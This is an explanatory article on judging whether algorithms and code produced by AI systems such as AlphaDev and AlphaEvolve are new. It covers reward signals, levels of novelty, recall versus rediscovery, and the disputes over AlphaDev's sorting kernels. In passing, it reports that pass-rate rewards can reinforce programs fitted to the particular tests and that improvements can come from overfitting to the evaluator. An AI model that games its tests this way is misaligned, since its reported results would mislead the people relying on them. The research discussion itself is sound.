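# Judging whether code and algorithms produced by AI systems are new

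## What does it mean for a program or an algorithm to be new?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing something. A program is such a method written in a programming language so that a machine can carry it out. People have been publishing both for several generations in textbooks, papers, patents, code repositories and forum posts, and large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants) learn from much of this material. So when a company announces that its AI system has found a new algorithm, somebody may have already published it years earlier, and the system may have learned it from that publication.

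A novelty claim is a statement that nobody knew a program, algorithm or result before an AI system produced it. Any earlier paper, program, patent or post that contains the thing claimed as new is prior work, and it refutes the claim. Google DeepMind made two well-known novelty claims, one for sorting code found by its system AlphaDev (2023) and one for AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying 4×4 matrices (2025). Computer science has no agreed equivalent of the legal standards patent offices use for newness, and people who argue about a machine-found program often mean different things by "new".

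### How an evaluator steers a system

A language model first learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a very large collection of prose and code. The result is called the base model. Developers then usually improve its programming through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, an automatic check called the evaluator scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to write more programs like those that scored well.

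For code, the usual evaluator is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe this as a standard recipe and write the score down exactly. If a problem comes with K tests, and s_k is 1 when the program passes test k and 0 when it fails, the pass rate is

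r = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K

and the conventional reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise. One failed test and the program earns nothing. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of programs for the same problem (16 in these experiments), and each program's reward counts relative to the group: subtract the group's average, then divide by its standard deviation. Say 4 of the 16 pass every test. The average is 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and each of the four comes out at (1 − 0.25)/0.43, roughly 1.7. Now suppose that one of the four is a textbook solution reproduced word for word, and another uses a method that nobody has ever published. Both get the same 1.7. The formula has no term through which the difference could enter.

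Other reward signals have the same gap. Some developers reward the share of tests passed, so that partial success counts, but Li and colleagues found that this can reinforce brute-force programs and programs fitted to the particular tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) bases its reward partly on diagnostics from compilers and type checkers, which flag errors in a program before it runs. Where speed matters, the evaluator times the program. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), finds that rewards for turning plain-language descriptions into code all aim for functional correctness, and it recommends using similarity scores only as a supplement. Rewarding similarity to a reference solution, if anything, favours code that already exists.

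An evaluator can also steer a system without retraining the model. In program evolution, the method AlphaEvolve uses, a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores the rewrites, and the better ones become the starting point for more rewriting. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a first program (typically a naive one), and a function that the system cannot modify. The loop compiles, scores and ranks each rewrite, and only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database from which the next round draws (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search procedures. Each procedure had a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to find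 the best mathematical object it could, and its score was the score of that object.

These systems keep their programs varied by comparing each one with others in the same run. This doesn't test whether a program is new outside that run, because a method from a 1970s textbook counts as new if the run has not yet tried it. An evaluator comes closer to testing real novelty when it has a list of records to beat. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a loop that fetches the current records from Packomania, a public website of best known circle packings, and tries to improve on them. It beat ten records for $28. Comparing results with the records shows that those ten packings are better than the ones listed, but not whether the programs that found them search in a new way.

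### Four things that can be new

A small example shows how many things "new" can attach to. The task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and here are four programs for it in the language Python. First, a plain loop, in which i runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    total = total + i
```

The same loop with renamed variables:

```
s = 0
for k in range(1, n + 1):
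    s = s + k
```

An unrolled loop, which takes the numbers two at a time and adds the last one separately if n is odd:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, n, 2):
    total = total + 2*i + 1
if n % 2 == 1:
    total = total + n
```

And a formula:

```
total = n * (n + 1) // 2
```

All four give 5050 for n = 100. Measured against the plain loop, the other three differ as follows.

| | Text | Program, after renaming and reordering | Method | Result (work for n = 100) |
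|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed loop | new | same | same | same: 100 rounds |
| Unrolled loop | new | new | arguable | 50 rounds |
| Formula | new | new | new | no loop, three operations |

The renamed loop is new as text, since it shares no line with the original. A language model can easily produce this kind of newness. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 moments at which a program-evolution run had reached a new best score and repeated the same prompt ten times for each. The median rate of exact reproduction was zero, but the replayed programs almost always ran, and they recovered a median 76 percent of the original score. Someone who compared only the text would have judged nearly all of them new.

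Renaming is easy to undo. If the first variable is always called a and the next one b, and statements whose order makes no difference are put into a fixed order, the plain loop and the renamed loop become the same program. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, go much further. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) shows four differently written functions that are indistinguishable to the compiler by the time it generates code. Renaming and reordering can't turn the unrolled loop back into the plain loop, though, because the unrolled loop relies on i + (i + 1) being equal to 2i + 1.

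It is harder to say when two programs use the same method. The formula surely has a method of its own. If the numbers 1 to n are written in a row, with the same numbers backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together come to n(n + 1) and one row to half of that. Nothing in the plain loop corresponds to this idea. The unrolled loop still works through every number, and most programmers would call it the plain loop's method done faster. But all three programs can be described as adding the numbers k at a time, using the fact that k consecutive numbers starting at i sum to k·i + k(k − 1)/2. With k = 1 this is the plain loop, and with k = 2 the unrolled one. With k = n there is a single round, starting at i = 1, and it computes n + n(n − 1)/2, which equals n(n + 1)/2. Each increase in k looks like a small change, but enough of them turn the plain loop into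 the formula.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, use gradual changes of this kind to argue that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One example is quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one element as a pivot and splitting the list around it. A common variant uses the median of a sample of three elements as the pivot. The sample can grow to five elements, then seven, and eventually the whole list, at which point finding the pivot is practically as hard as sorting. Another example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, which has a subtracting version and a dividing version. For 48 and 18, the first reaches 6 in four subtractions and the second in three divisions. Mathematicians today usually give the dividing version and call it Euclid's, although he wrote the subtracting one.

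They explain that the answer depends on who is asking and why. A difference in memory use matters to someone who has to run the program on a small device, but not to a mathematician who wants the idea for a proof. They observe that if X invents an algorithm and Y later modifies it, X is more likely than Y to say that the two are the same. This applies with some force to novelty claims, where a company is in Y's position and the author of an older paper is in X's.

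Others have been more hopeful about definitions. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, but he concedes in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) that "essentially" is partly subjective. A later paper, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance between programs, based on chains of transformations that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. A distance is at least a better fit for cases where sameness is a matter of degree.

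Results are easier to compare, because a speed, a bound or a record is usually a number, but they are a poor guide to method. A fast algorithm for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points gives the same answers as a brute-force search through every possible network. Pelleriti and colleagues write that a better number can come from new algorithmic structure, re-tuning of an existing strategy, recombination of ideas already in the model, or overfitting to the evaluator. In the 121 runs they examined, the most common kind of edit was a change to the program's numerical settings. A record may therefore be new even when the algorithm is not, and anyone who bases a novelty claim on a record ought to say which is meant.

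### New to whom?

Each comparison so far has been with the plain loop, but whether code counts as new depends on what it is compared with. In *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025), the C++ developer Matt Godbolt gave a plain summing loop to two compilers. GCC produced the unrolled version, which adds two numbers per round. Clang replaced the loop with a formula equivalent to v(v − 1)/2, the sum of the numbers below v. Godbolt had worked with compilers for more than twenty years and could hardly believe this when he first saw it. Clang's output was new in text, program, method and speed compared with his source file, but the formula is very old and appears in school algebra books.

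An AI system's output can be compared with at least three things to judge whether it is new: what the system itself knows, its training data, and the published record. A model does not retain everything in its training data, so a program in that data can still be, for practical purposes, new to the model. Some published work, such as papers that exist only in print, never reached the training data. The system may also have learned something from the user's prompt rather than from its training data or the published record. This happened when Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, which are a certain kind of set of points in a finite grid. In a plane of q² points, the sets it found at first left out only about q log q points. They then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how, and it immediately began finding sets that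 left out roughly that many.

Margaret Boden, who worked on the philosophy of cognitive science, distinguishes two senses of "new". In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before. Both kinds of idea must also be surprising and valuable. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but not every P-creative idea is H-creative, and Boden sees no shame in having an idea that someone else had first. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who, without having read *Macbeth*, compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden thinks the girl deserves credit unless the adult she was talking to had been feeding her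 the key ideas.

Human mathematicians also regularly rediscover known results. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, cites the theorems that relate the centre of mass of a shape to the surfaces and volumes it sweeps out. Pappus had them around 300 AD, and Paul Guldin and others found them again in the early seventeenth century. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) mentions that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems of Paul Erdős whose answers were already in print. Rediscovery is therefore not a sign of cheating. But it is harder to establish that a language model had not already seen a result than it is for the girl in Boden's story, who has read little and can be asked, because the model's training data includes a sizeable share of everything on the internet.

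### "Was it already known?" and "Did the system recall it?"

Boden's distinction raises two questions about any program a machine produces. The first is whether prior work exists. The second is whether the system recalled the program, producing it because it or a close variant was in the training data, or found it by search or reasoning. People who disagree about whether a program is new tend to treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

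| | The system recalled it | The system found it |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | A chatbot gives n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of 1 to n, as thousands of textbooks do. | A blind search over short formulas, with no language model in it, tries combinations until n(n + 1)/2 fits the first twenty sums. |
| Not known, as far as anyone had noticed | A model reproduces a shortcut from a forgotten forum post in its training data, which no specialist has read. | A search turns up a circle packing better than any that people had found or written down. |

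The top right cell is rediscovery, which means finding something that others already knew. The bottom left cell is strictly a contradiction, because a forum post counts as prior work. In practice it is the cell to worry about, because the experts say in good faith that they have never seen the shortcut, and the novelty claim stands until somebody finds the post.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, sorted their results in much this way. Their research agent, Aletheia, which they built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, worked on Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Of 13 useful results, five were full or partial solutions for which the researchers could find no prior work, three were correct solutions that human checkers then found in the literature, and five were published solutions that Aletheia itself had identified. The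 researchers checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not taken the three solutions later found in the literature directly from the published versions, and on that basis they call them independent rediscoveries. They acknowledge that the logs cannot rule out a solution absorbed during training, a danger they name "subconscious plagiarism". For these three problems, then, the answer to the first question is definite, because a published solution exists, but the answer to the second is a reasonable guess.

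Results move between the rows as people search. One of the three, Erdős problem 397, turned out to be a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Results move between the columns less often, partly because hardly anyone keeps track of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises the community register of AI work on Erdős problems. The register has separate categories for results where comparable literature has not been found, was found afterwards, or was known beforehand, and it also grades human involvement, but none of those categories concerns recall.

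AlphaEvolve's work on the Kakeya problem shows why it matters whether a system has already seen earlier work. The problem asks for small sets in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one exactly, up to trivial changes of variable, outside a three-dimensional part of the space, and was fairly similar inside it. Georgiev and colleagues regard this as a great example of the system finding deep structure, especially since they had not explicitly given it the paper. This is good evidence that the paper was not in the prompt, but the language model that rewrote the programs may have been trained on it, so a sceptic could count the same construction as a reproduction of known work.

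## Was AlphaDev's sorting code new?

In June 2023 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaDev had found faster ways to sort very short lists. Programs that sort long lists usually cut them into short pieces and sort each piece with a sorting kernel, a very short program for a fixed small number of values. The kernels for three, four and five values (sort3, sort4 and sort5) therefore run extremely often. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) claimed that AlphaDev had discovered "hitherto unknown routines" that beat the best human ones. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, had added code based on them to libc++, its standard library for C++. The company's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reported speedups of up to 70 percent and compared the discovery to "move 37",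 the surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Building a program one instruction at a time

AlphaDev writes assembly code, the instructions a processor carries out, such as copying a value from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor) or comparing two registers. The researchers set this task up as a single-player game. The program starts empty, and each move adds one instruction at the end. After each move, an evaluator runs the unfinished program on test inputs and compares the output with the correctly sorted values. Three values have only 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so the evaluator can try them all. The reward combines correctness with either the program's length or its speed.

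AlphaDev's neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory. It proposes promising next instructions and predicts the eventual reward. A tree search uses these outputs to look several instructions ahead, and the network then learns from the completed attempts. The design extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess and Go. Training took two days at most.

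AlphaDev learned to write sort3, sort4 and sort5 without seeing any human code, unlike systems built on language models. People did supply rules that narrowed the search, such as reading memory locations in order and never making two comparisons in a row. For the larger kernels, sort6 to sort8, Mankowitz and colleagues mention in their supplement that they also gave it correct but slower programs as demonstrations. But none of the rules contains a way of sorting, so AlphaDev almost certainly did not recall the three kernels that went into the library, and if somebody already had them, it rediscovered them.

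These are the lengths of its shortest programs, in instructions. The VarSort programs accept any list up to the stated size.

| Program | AlphaDev | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| sort3 | 17 | 18 |
| sort4 | 28 | 28 |
| sort5 | 42 | 46 |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 |

For the fixed sizes, the human baselines are sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare the values in two given positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Sorting three values takes three steps, sorting four takes five, and the usual network for five takes nine. On x86, the processor family of Intel and AMD, each step takes four instructions. One copies a value to a spare register, one compares the two values, and two are conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison had a particular result. Sort3 therefore takes 3 × 4 = 12 instructions,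 plus three to load the values from memory and three to store them, for a total of 18. The same calculation gives 20 + 8 = 28 for sort4 and 36 + 10 = 46 for sort5.

### The copy that AlphaDev left out

AlphaDev saved its one instruction in sort3 with what DeepMind calls the swap move. Call the three values A, B and C, and take 5, 9 and 2 as an example. The network first puts B and C in order, so that B = 2 and C = 9. Then it compares A with C, and finally the smaller of those two with B. Written as formulas, the last two steps compute

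- first output: min(A, B, C)
- second output: max(min(A, C), B)
- third output: max(A, C)

which gives 2, 5 and 9. But the opening step has guaranteed that B ≤ C. C can't be smaller than B, so it makes no difference to the minimum, and min(A, B) will do for the first output. In the example, min(5, 2, 9) and min(5, 2) are both 2.

The shortcut fails without the guarantee. If the program skipped the opening step and applied the shortened formulas to 5, 9 and 2, it would compute min(5, 9) = 5, then max(2, 9) = 9, then max(5, 2) = 5. The output would be 5, 9, 5, with the 2 missing.

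The simpler formula saves an instruction because the program no longer has to copy a value. Before the last step, one register holds m, the smaller of A and C. The program needs both the smaller and the larger of m and B, and a conditional move overwrites its target, so the standard code first copies m into a second register. AlphaDev's program instead uses a register that still holds A. If B is the smaller value, B overwrites A. If m is smaller than B, then m can't be C, because C is at least as large as B, so m must be A, which the register already holds.

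In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) lists the 18 instructions, marks this copy, and notes that the program is correct with or without it. Justine, who writes a C library, isn't surprised that no one noticed this for decades, since the line looks as if it does something.

A second trick, the copy move, works the same way inside a kernel that sorts eight values. Earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C), so the program can compute max(B, min(A, C)) instead of max(B, min(A, C, D)), which saves one instruction.

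### A different plan for lists of up to four

VarSort4 shows a bigger difference. The human baseline checks the length of the list and then runs a separate network for two, three or four values. AlphaDev's program runs a two-value sort if the length is two. Otherwise it sorts the first three values before checking whether there is a fourth. If there is, a simplified routine puts it in its place. Given 7, 2, 9, 4, the program first produces 2, 7, 9 and then inserts the 4. The routine can be short because three of its four values are already in order.

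Mankowitz and colleagues call this a "completely different approach", and it is different from their baseline, a program that picks the matching network for each input length. But they defined that baseline themselves, and a programmer who wanted compact code would not necessarily write it that way. Nearly halving the program's length also made it little faster. When they trained AlphaDev for speed instead of length, its VarSort4 ran about 5 percent faster than the baseline.

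### The first objections

Two days after the announcement, the web developer Bjarnason (2023), in *AlphaDev uncovered new sorting algorithms that led to improvements in the LLVM*, quoted a critic who claimed to know "a thing or two about sorting". The critic wrote that "No new algorithms were uncovered" and that the work had not led to the claimed improvements. In the full reply, on a programmers' forum, the critic argued that AlphaDev's sort3 was simply an unrolled insertion sort with one copy instruction saved, and that the 70 percent gain came from libc++ having lacked an efficient branchless network, which people had written long before. The critic called the research good and objected only to the claims.

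Insertion sort is a textbook method that takes the values one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. In Justine's translation of the libc++ patch into plain C, sort3 makes two calls. The first puts b and c in order, and the second sorts all three values on the assumption that b and c are already sorted. This is insertion sort for three values, written out without a loop. However, a textbook description of insertion sort doesn't show that one of the copies is unnecessary on an x86 processor. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the method is new, but not the claim that the 17-instruction program is.

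The second point concerns branches, where a program continues in one of two ways depending on a comparison. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often with unsorted data. Branchless code avoids this by using conditional moves. The old libc++ sort3 used ordinary if-statements, and Justine found that compilers turned code of this kind into many branches.

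DeepMind's own numbers support the critic here. In the supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues compare the new kernels with the old library code. For 32-bit integers on an Intel Skylake processor, the time per element changed like this:

| Kernel | Old libc++ | New libc++ | Change | Instructions AlphaDev saved against the human network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort3 | 4.86 ns | 2.18 ns | −55% | 1 |
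| sort4 | 5.43 ns | 1.96 ns | −64% | 0 |
| sort5 | 6.79 ns | 1.98 ns | −71% | 3 in the library version |

Sort4 became 64 percent faster even though AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the human network. In Justine's translation, the new sort4 is five ordinary compare-and-swap steps with no swap move. Results on ARM processors also suggest that the speedups did not depend on the swap move. ARM's conditional instruction can write its result to a third register, so, as Justine shows, the code needs no copies for the swap move to remove. Sort3 still became 51 percent faster on ARM.

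Ullrich and Hack (2024), two computer scientists at Saarland University, tested this more directly in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* by timing many programs that sort three values on the same machine. A hand-written version with ordinary if-statements took 27.7 milliseconds. Another hand-written version, which the compiler turned into 18 branchless instructions, took 6.6 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's 17 instructions took 6.7. The program ran about four times as fast without branches, but removing the copy as well made no visible difference.

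The *Nature* paper credits the improvement to "both the branchless conditional assembly" and the swap move. That is accurate but incomplete, because it doesn't say that one contributed much more than the other. The announcement says only that new algorithms led to the gain.

The kernels could speed up the sorting of long lists only slightly, because they do only part of the work. DeepMind's figure of about 1.7 percent for more than 250,000 elements matches its result for 32-bit integers on ARM. The gain was about 1 percent on Skylake, and there was no significant difference on an AMD processor. Sorting floating-point numbers on Skylake became 1.2 percent slower. Justine's own sorting program processed 255 megabytes per second with the kernels, compared with 275 when plain insertion sort handled the short pieces.

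Another dispute concerned the claim that this was the first change to "this part" of the library in over a decade. The critic had reported in 2014 that libc++'s sort could become extremely slow on unfavourable input, and a fix arrived in 2021. *A New Implementation for std sort* (2023), a set of slides from the LLVM project, shows that such a fix can cut the time per element from 61,431 nanoseconds to 210 on an input of 262,144 elements designed to defeat the old method. The fix doesn't contradict the *Nature* paper, which claims only that nobody had changed the three small routines, but a reader of the announcement could easily take "this part" to mean more than those routines.

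### Was it a missed compiler optimisation?

A programmer who said he had reviewed both the sorting code and DeepMind's similar work on hashing said the work mostly consisted of finding optimisations that compilers had missed. He called it a great incremental change but saw no completely new approach in it. He also warned that removing an instruction doesn't always make a program faster, because processors carry out several instructions at once.

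Ullrich and Hack's analysis partly contradicts him. Compilers routinely remove unnecessary copies, usually by tracking which registers are in use, but this copy is unnecessary because certain values can't be smaller than certain others. To remove it, a compiler would have to reason about minimums and maximums across several steps. The classical optimisations don't do this, so the ordinary compilers of 2023 weren't built to handle this case.

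Superoptimisers do handle such cases. They search for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that does a given job, trying out sequences instead of applying a fixed list of improvements. In 2013, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken published a well-known superoptimiser that makes random changes to a program. AlphaDev belongs to this tradition, and Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with their own adaptation of the 2013 method. The adaptation couldn't find the shortest kernels when it started from an empty program. When it started from a correct sorting network, it found kernels as short as AlphaDev's for sort3, sort4 and sort5. Ullrich and Hack report that it needed 0.4 seconds for three values, while AlphaDev needed six minutes.

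A superoptimiser tuned for sorting could have found the unnecessary copy from an existing network, without reinforcement learning. The tuning mattered, because when Ullrich and Hack ran the original 2013 tool on sort3, it failed to reach the minimum even from a correct network. AlphaDev's advantage was greater for VarSort, where the programs contain branches and the random search got stuck even with a good starting program. Even if a search using less computation could have found a program in under a second, the program is still new if nobody had run that search.

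### Is 17 the minimum?

The *Nature* paper also claims that AlphaDev's sort 3 program is as short as possible, not just shorter than human versions. The researchers searched by brute force through roughly 10³² possible programs, using shortcuts to skip many of them, and concluded after more than three days that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3".

Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, presented two programs for sorting three values. The first has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It loads the first two values and puts them in order, then compares the larger with the third. If the third is at least as large, the program stores the result and stops. Otherwise it swaps those two and repeats the loop. For the list 5, 9, 2, the first pass leaves 5 and 9 in place, then swaps 9 and 2 to give 5, 2, 9. The second pass puts 5 and 2 in order, and the program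 stops. The program is shorter than AlphaDev's, but because the loop runs twice on this list, the processor executes 20 instructions, three more than with AlphaDev's program. For a list that is already sorted, it executes only ten.

Neri anticipated the reply that DeepMind had meant only programs without branches, and his second program, with 15 instructions, has none. It tests whether B < A, C < B and C < A, which is enough to determine the order, and packs the three results into one number. A table prepared in advance then gives each value's position. For 5, 9, 2 the results are no, yes and yes, and the table puts the 5 in the middle, the 9 at the end and the 2 at the front. The table takes up 24 bytes of memory, which the instruction count doesn't include.

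Both programs are correct, so the sentence in *Nature* is false as it stands. AlphaDev built its fixed-size kernels from copies, comparisons and conditional moves, while Neri also used backward jumps and instructions that add with a carry or look up a byte. Ullrich and Hack presume that DeepMind's brute-force search covered only the small set of instructions AlphaDev used, and they confirm the minimum for that set. They also found that with x86 instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly, a kernel can sort three values in eight instructions, not counting loads and stores, compared with 11 for the best kernel using conditional moves. The eight-instruction kernel was also faster, taking 4.57 milliseconds against 5.80. A claim that a program is the shortest possible therefore means little unless the allowed instructions are specified.

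Neri also disputed the claim that AlphaDev's code was faster. He wrote a plain C version of sort3, which compilers turned into 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's code took 7 to 29 percent longer on four combinations of compiler and processor. He did not claim his version was original, since someone had very likely written it before. Ullrich and Hack's results are more mixed. AlphaDev's program was faster than Neri's best when they tested sort3 by itself (6.7 milliseconds against 7.1), but slower when they built both into quicksort or into mergesort, another standard method for long lists. The differences are so small that which program is faster depends on the compiler, the processor and the surrounding program.

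### All the shortest programs for three values

Ullrich and Hack's main contribution is a search that finds every shortest kernel for three values. For each unfinished program, it records what the registers would contain for every possible input order. These records start as the six orders of 1, 2 and 3. Each added instruction updates all six, and a program is finished when all six are 1, 2, 3.

Most unfinished programs can be discarded early. If an instruction overwrites the only remaining copy of a value, no later instruction can recover it. If two programs leave the same contents in the registers for all inputs, the search needs to keep only one. The search also calculates beforehand how many instructions each order needs on its own, and drops a program when any order can't be sorted with the instructions that remain. It then prioritizes the programs that leave the fewest different orders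 to sort. Suppose four orders are left: 1 2 3, 1 3 2, 2 1 3 and 2 3 1. Sorting the second and third positions turns them into 1 2 3, 1 2 3, 2 1 3 and 2 1 3, which leaves only two different orders.

On an ordinary computer, the search found a shortest kernel for three values in 97 milliseconds, while DeepMind had reported that AlphaDev took about six minutes on specialised chips. For five values, the search took 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours for AlphaDev. The comparison is imperfect because Ullrich and Hack couldn't run AlphaDev and relied on the published times. Their fastest setting also discards candidates that might have led to other shortest programs, though a setting that keeps all the shortest programs still took only 629 milliseconds. Their shortcuts are specific to sorting, and they designed them after AlphaDev had shown that shorter kernels existed.

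Their shortest kernels for three values have 11 instructions, which is consistent with AlphaDev's 17 because the two counts cover different work. The kernels start and end with the values in registers, while AlphaDev's program also uses three instructions to load the values from memory and three to store them back. Apart from those six instructions, both programs consist of three comparisons, six conditional moves and two copies between registers.

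There are 5,602 such programs, but they use only 23 different combinations of commands. Ullrich and Hack explain that many differ only in the order of their instructions and the names of their registers. Such changes make a program new only as text, though they do affect speed. All the programs have the same length, but the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's program ranked about 1,500th in speed.

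Ullrich and Hack spent two weeks checking that no kernel of 19 instructions can sort four values. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with loads and stores, which is the length of the standard human network. AlphaDev only tied with people on four values because no shorter kernel exists within this set of instructions. Ullrich and Hack have no such proof for five values. They give the shortest length as about 33 without loads and stores, which corresponds to the 43-instruction version that DeepMind adapted for libc++. AlphaDev's own best version, with 42 instructions, would come to 32 on the same count, and the true minimum could be lower.

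### New at which level?

| | Text | Program, after renaming and reordering | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort3 | new | apparently new | known | one instruction fewer on x86, no clear gain in speed |
| VarSort4 | new | new against DeepMind's baseline | known | 29 instructions fewer, about 5 percent faster when trained for speed |
| libc++ patch | new | sort3 and sort5 use the swap move, sort4 is a standard network | known | much faster on short lists than the old library |

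DeepMind's novelty claim is strongest for sort3 as a program. Neri's paper and Ullrich and Hack's are about the program's length and speed, not its novelty, but neither mentions an earlier program that leaves out the copy. This is only weak evidence of novelty, since an old assembly routine with the same trick could exist unnoticed in somebody's code. The evidence for VarSort4 is weaker, because the researchers compared it with a baseline they defined themselves, which can't show what other programmers had already written.

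"Known" in the method column is harsher than DeepMind's wording, and one could argue that VarSort4's method is new because it neatly sorts three values before checking for a fourth. The table calls it known because adding one more value to a list already in order is the basic step of insertion sort. AlphaDev rediscovered that step without being given any sorting programs.

Users of libc++ got the gain in the last row because of AlphaDev, but most of it came from a technique that programmers already knew and nobody had added to the library.

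## Was AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying 4×4 matrices new?

AlphaEvolve, the program-evolution system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of 16 numbers) with 48 multiplications. DeepMind compared this with a 49-multiplication method based on the German mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 work. But others had published methods with 48 and 46 multiplications by 1970, so whether AlphaEvolve's method was new depends on which earlier methods count as comparable.

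### Why specialists count multiplications

To find each number in the product of two matrices A and B, you multiply the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and add up the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top left number is a11·b11 + a12·b21, where a12 is the number in row 1 and column 2 of A. The product has four numbers and each takes two multiplications, so this school method takes 8 multiplications in total. For 4×4 matrices, the product has 16 numbers and each takes four multiplications, for a total of 64.

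Strassen needed only seven for the 2×2 case. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his products:

```
p1 = a11 (b12 - b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11
p4 = (a12 - a22) (b21 + b22)
p5 = (a11 + a22) (b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 (b21 - b11)
p7 = (a21 - a11) (b11 + b12)

c11 = p5 + p4 - p2 + p6      c12 = p2 + p1
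c21 = p6 + p3                c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 - p3
```

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are −2, 24, 35, −30, 65, 8 and 22. Combining them as in the last two lines gives 19, 22, 43 and 50, the same result as the school method.

Strassen's method is a poor choice for 2×2 matrices of plain numbers, since it saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. It becomes useful when a11, a12 and the other entries are blocks of a larger matrix. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns can be divided into four 500×500 blocks. Adding two blocks takes 250,000 additions, while multiplying them by the school method takes 125 million multiplications, so avoiding one of the eight block products saves far more work than the extra additions add. Each of the seven remaining block products can be computed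 the same way, using smaller blocks each time. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices using seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 in total.

Suppose a method multiplies 4×4 matrices with r multiplications and also works on blocks. A matrix with n = 4^k rows then takes r^k multiplications, which is the same as n raised to the power log₄ r. This power is the method's exponent:

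- 64 multiplications: log₄ 64 = 3
- 49 multiplications: log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807
- 48 multiplications: log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792

For matrices with 1,024 rows (k = 5), the 49-multiplication method needs about 282 million multiplications and the 48-multiplication method about 255 million, or about 10 percent fewer. The school method needs more than a billion.

All of this works only if the method keeps the factors in order. Unlike numbers, matrices usually give a different product when their order is swapped. For example, if A has the rows 0 1 and 0 0, and B has the rows 0 0 and 1 0, then AB has its only 1 in the top left corner and BA has it in the bottom right. In each of Strassen's products, the part from A is on the left and the part from B is on the right, so the formulas stay correct when blocks replace the numbers. The smallest number of multiplications needed under this rule is called the rank of matrix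 multiplication for the given size. Mathematicians have proved that it is 7 for 2×2 matrices, but nobody knows it for 3×3 or 4×4.

### What DeepMind claimed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call the new method the "first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting" in the abstract of their white paper, *AlphaEvolve*. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes Strassen's algorithm as "previously known as the best in this setting". The setting is multiplying 4×4 complex matrices by a method that does not rely on swapping the order of factors in a product. People repeating the claim can easily leave out "in this setting", but "the first improvement in 56 years" is false without it.

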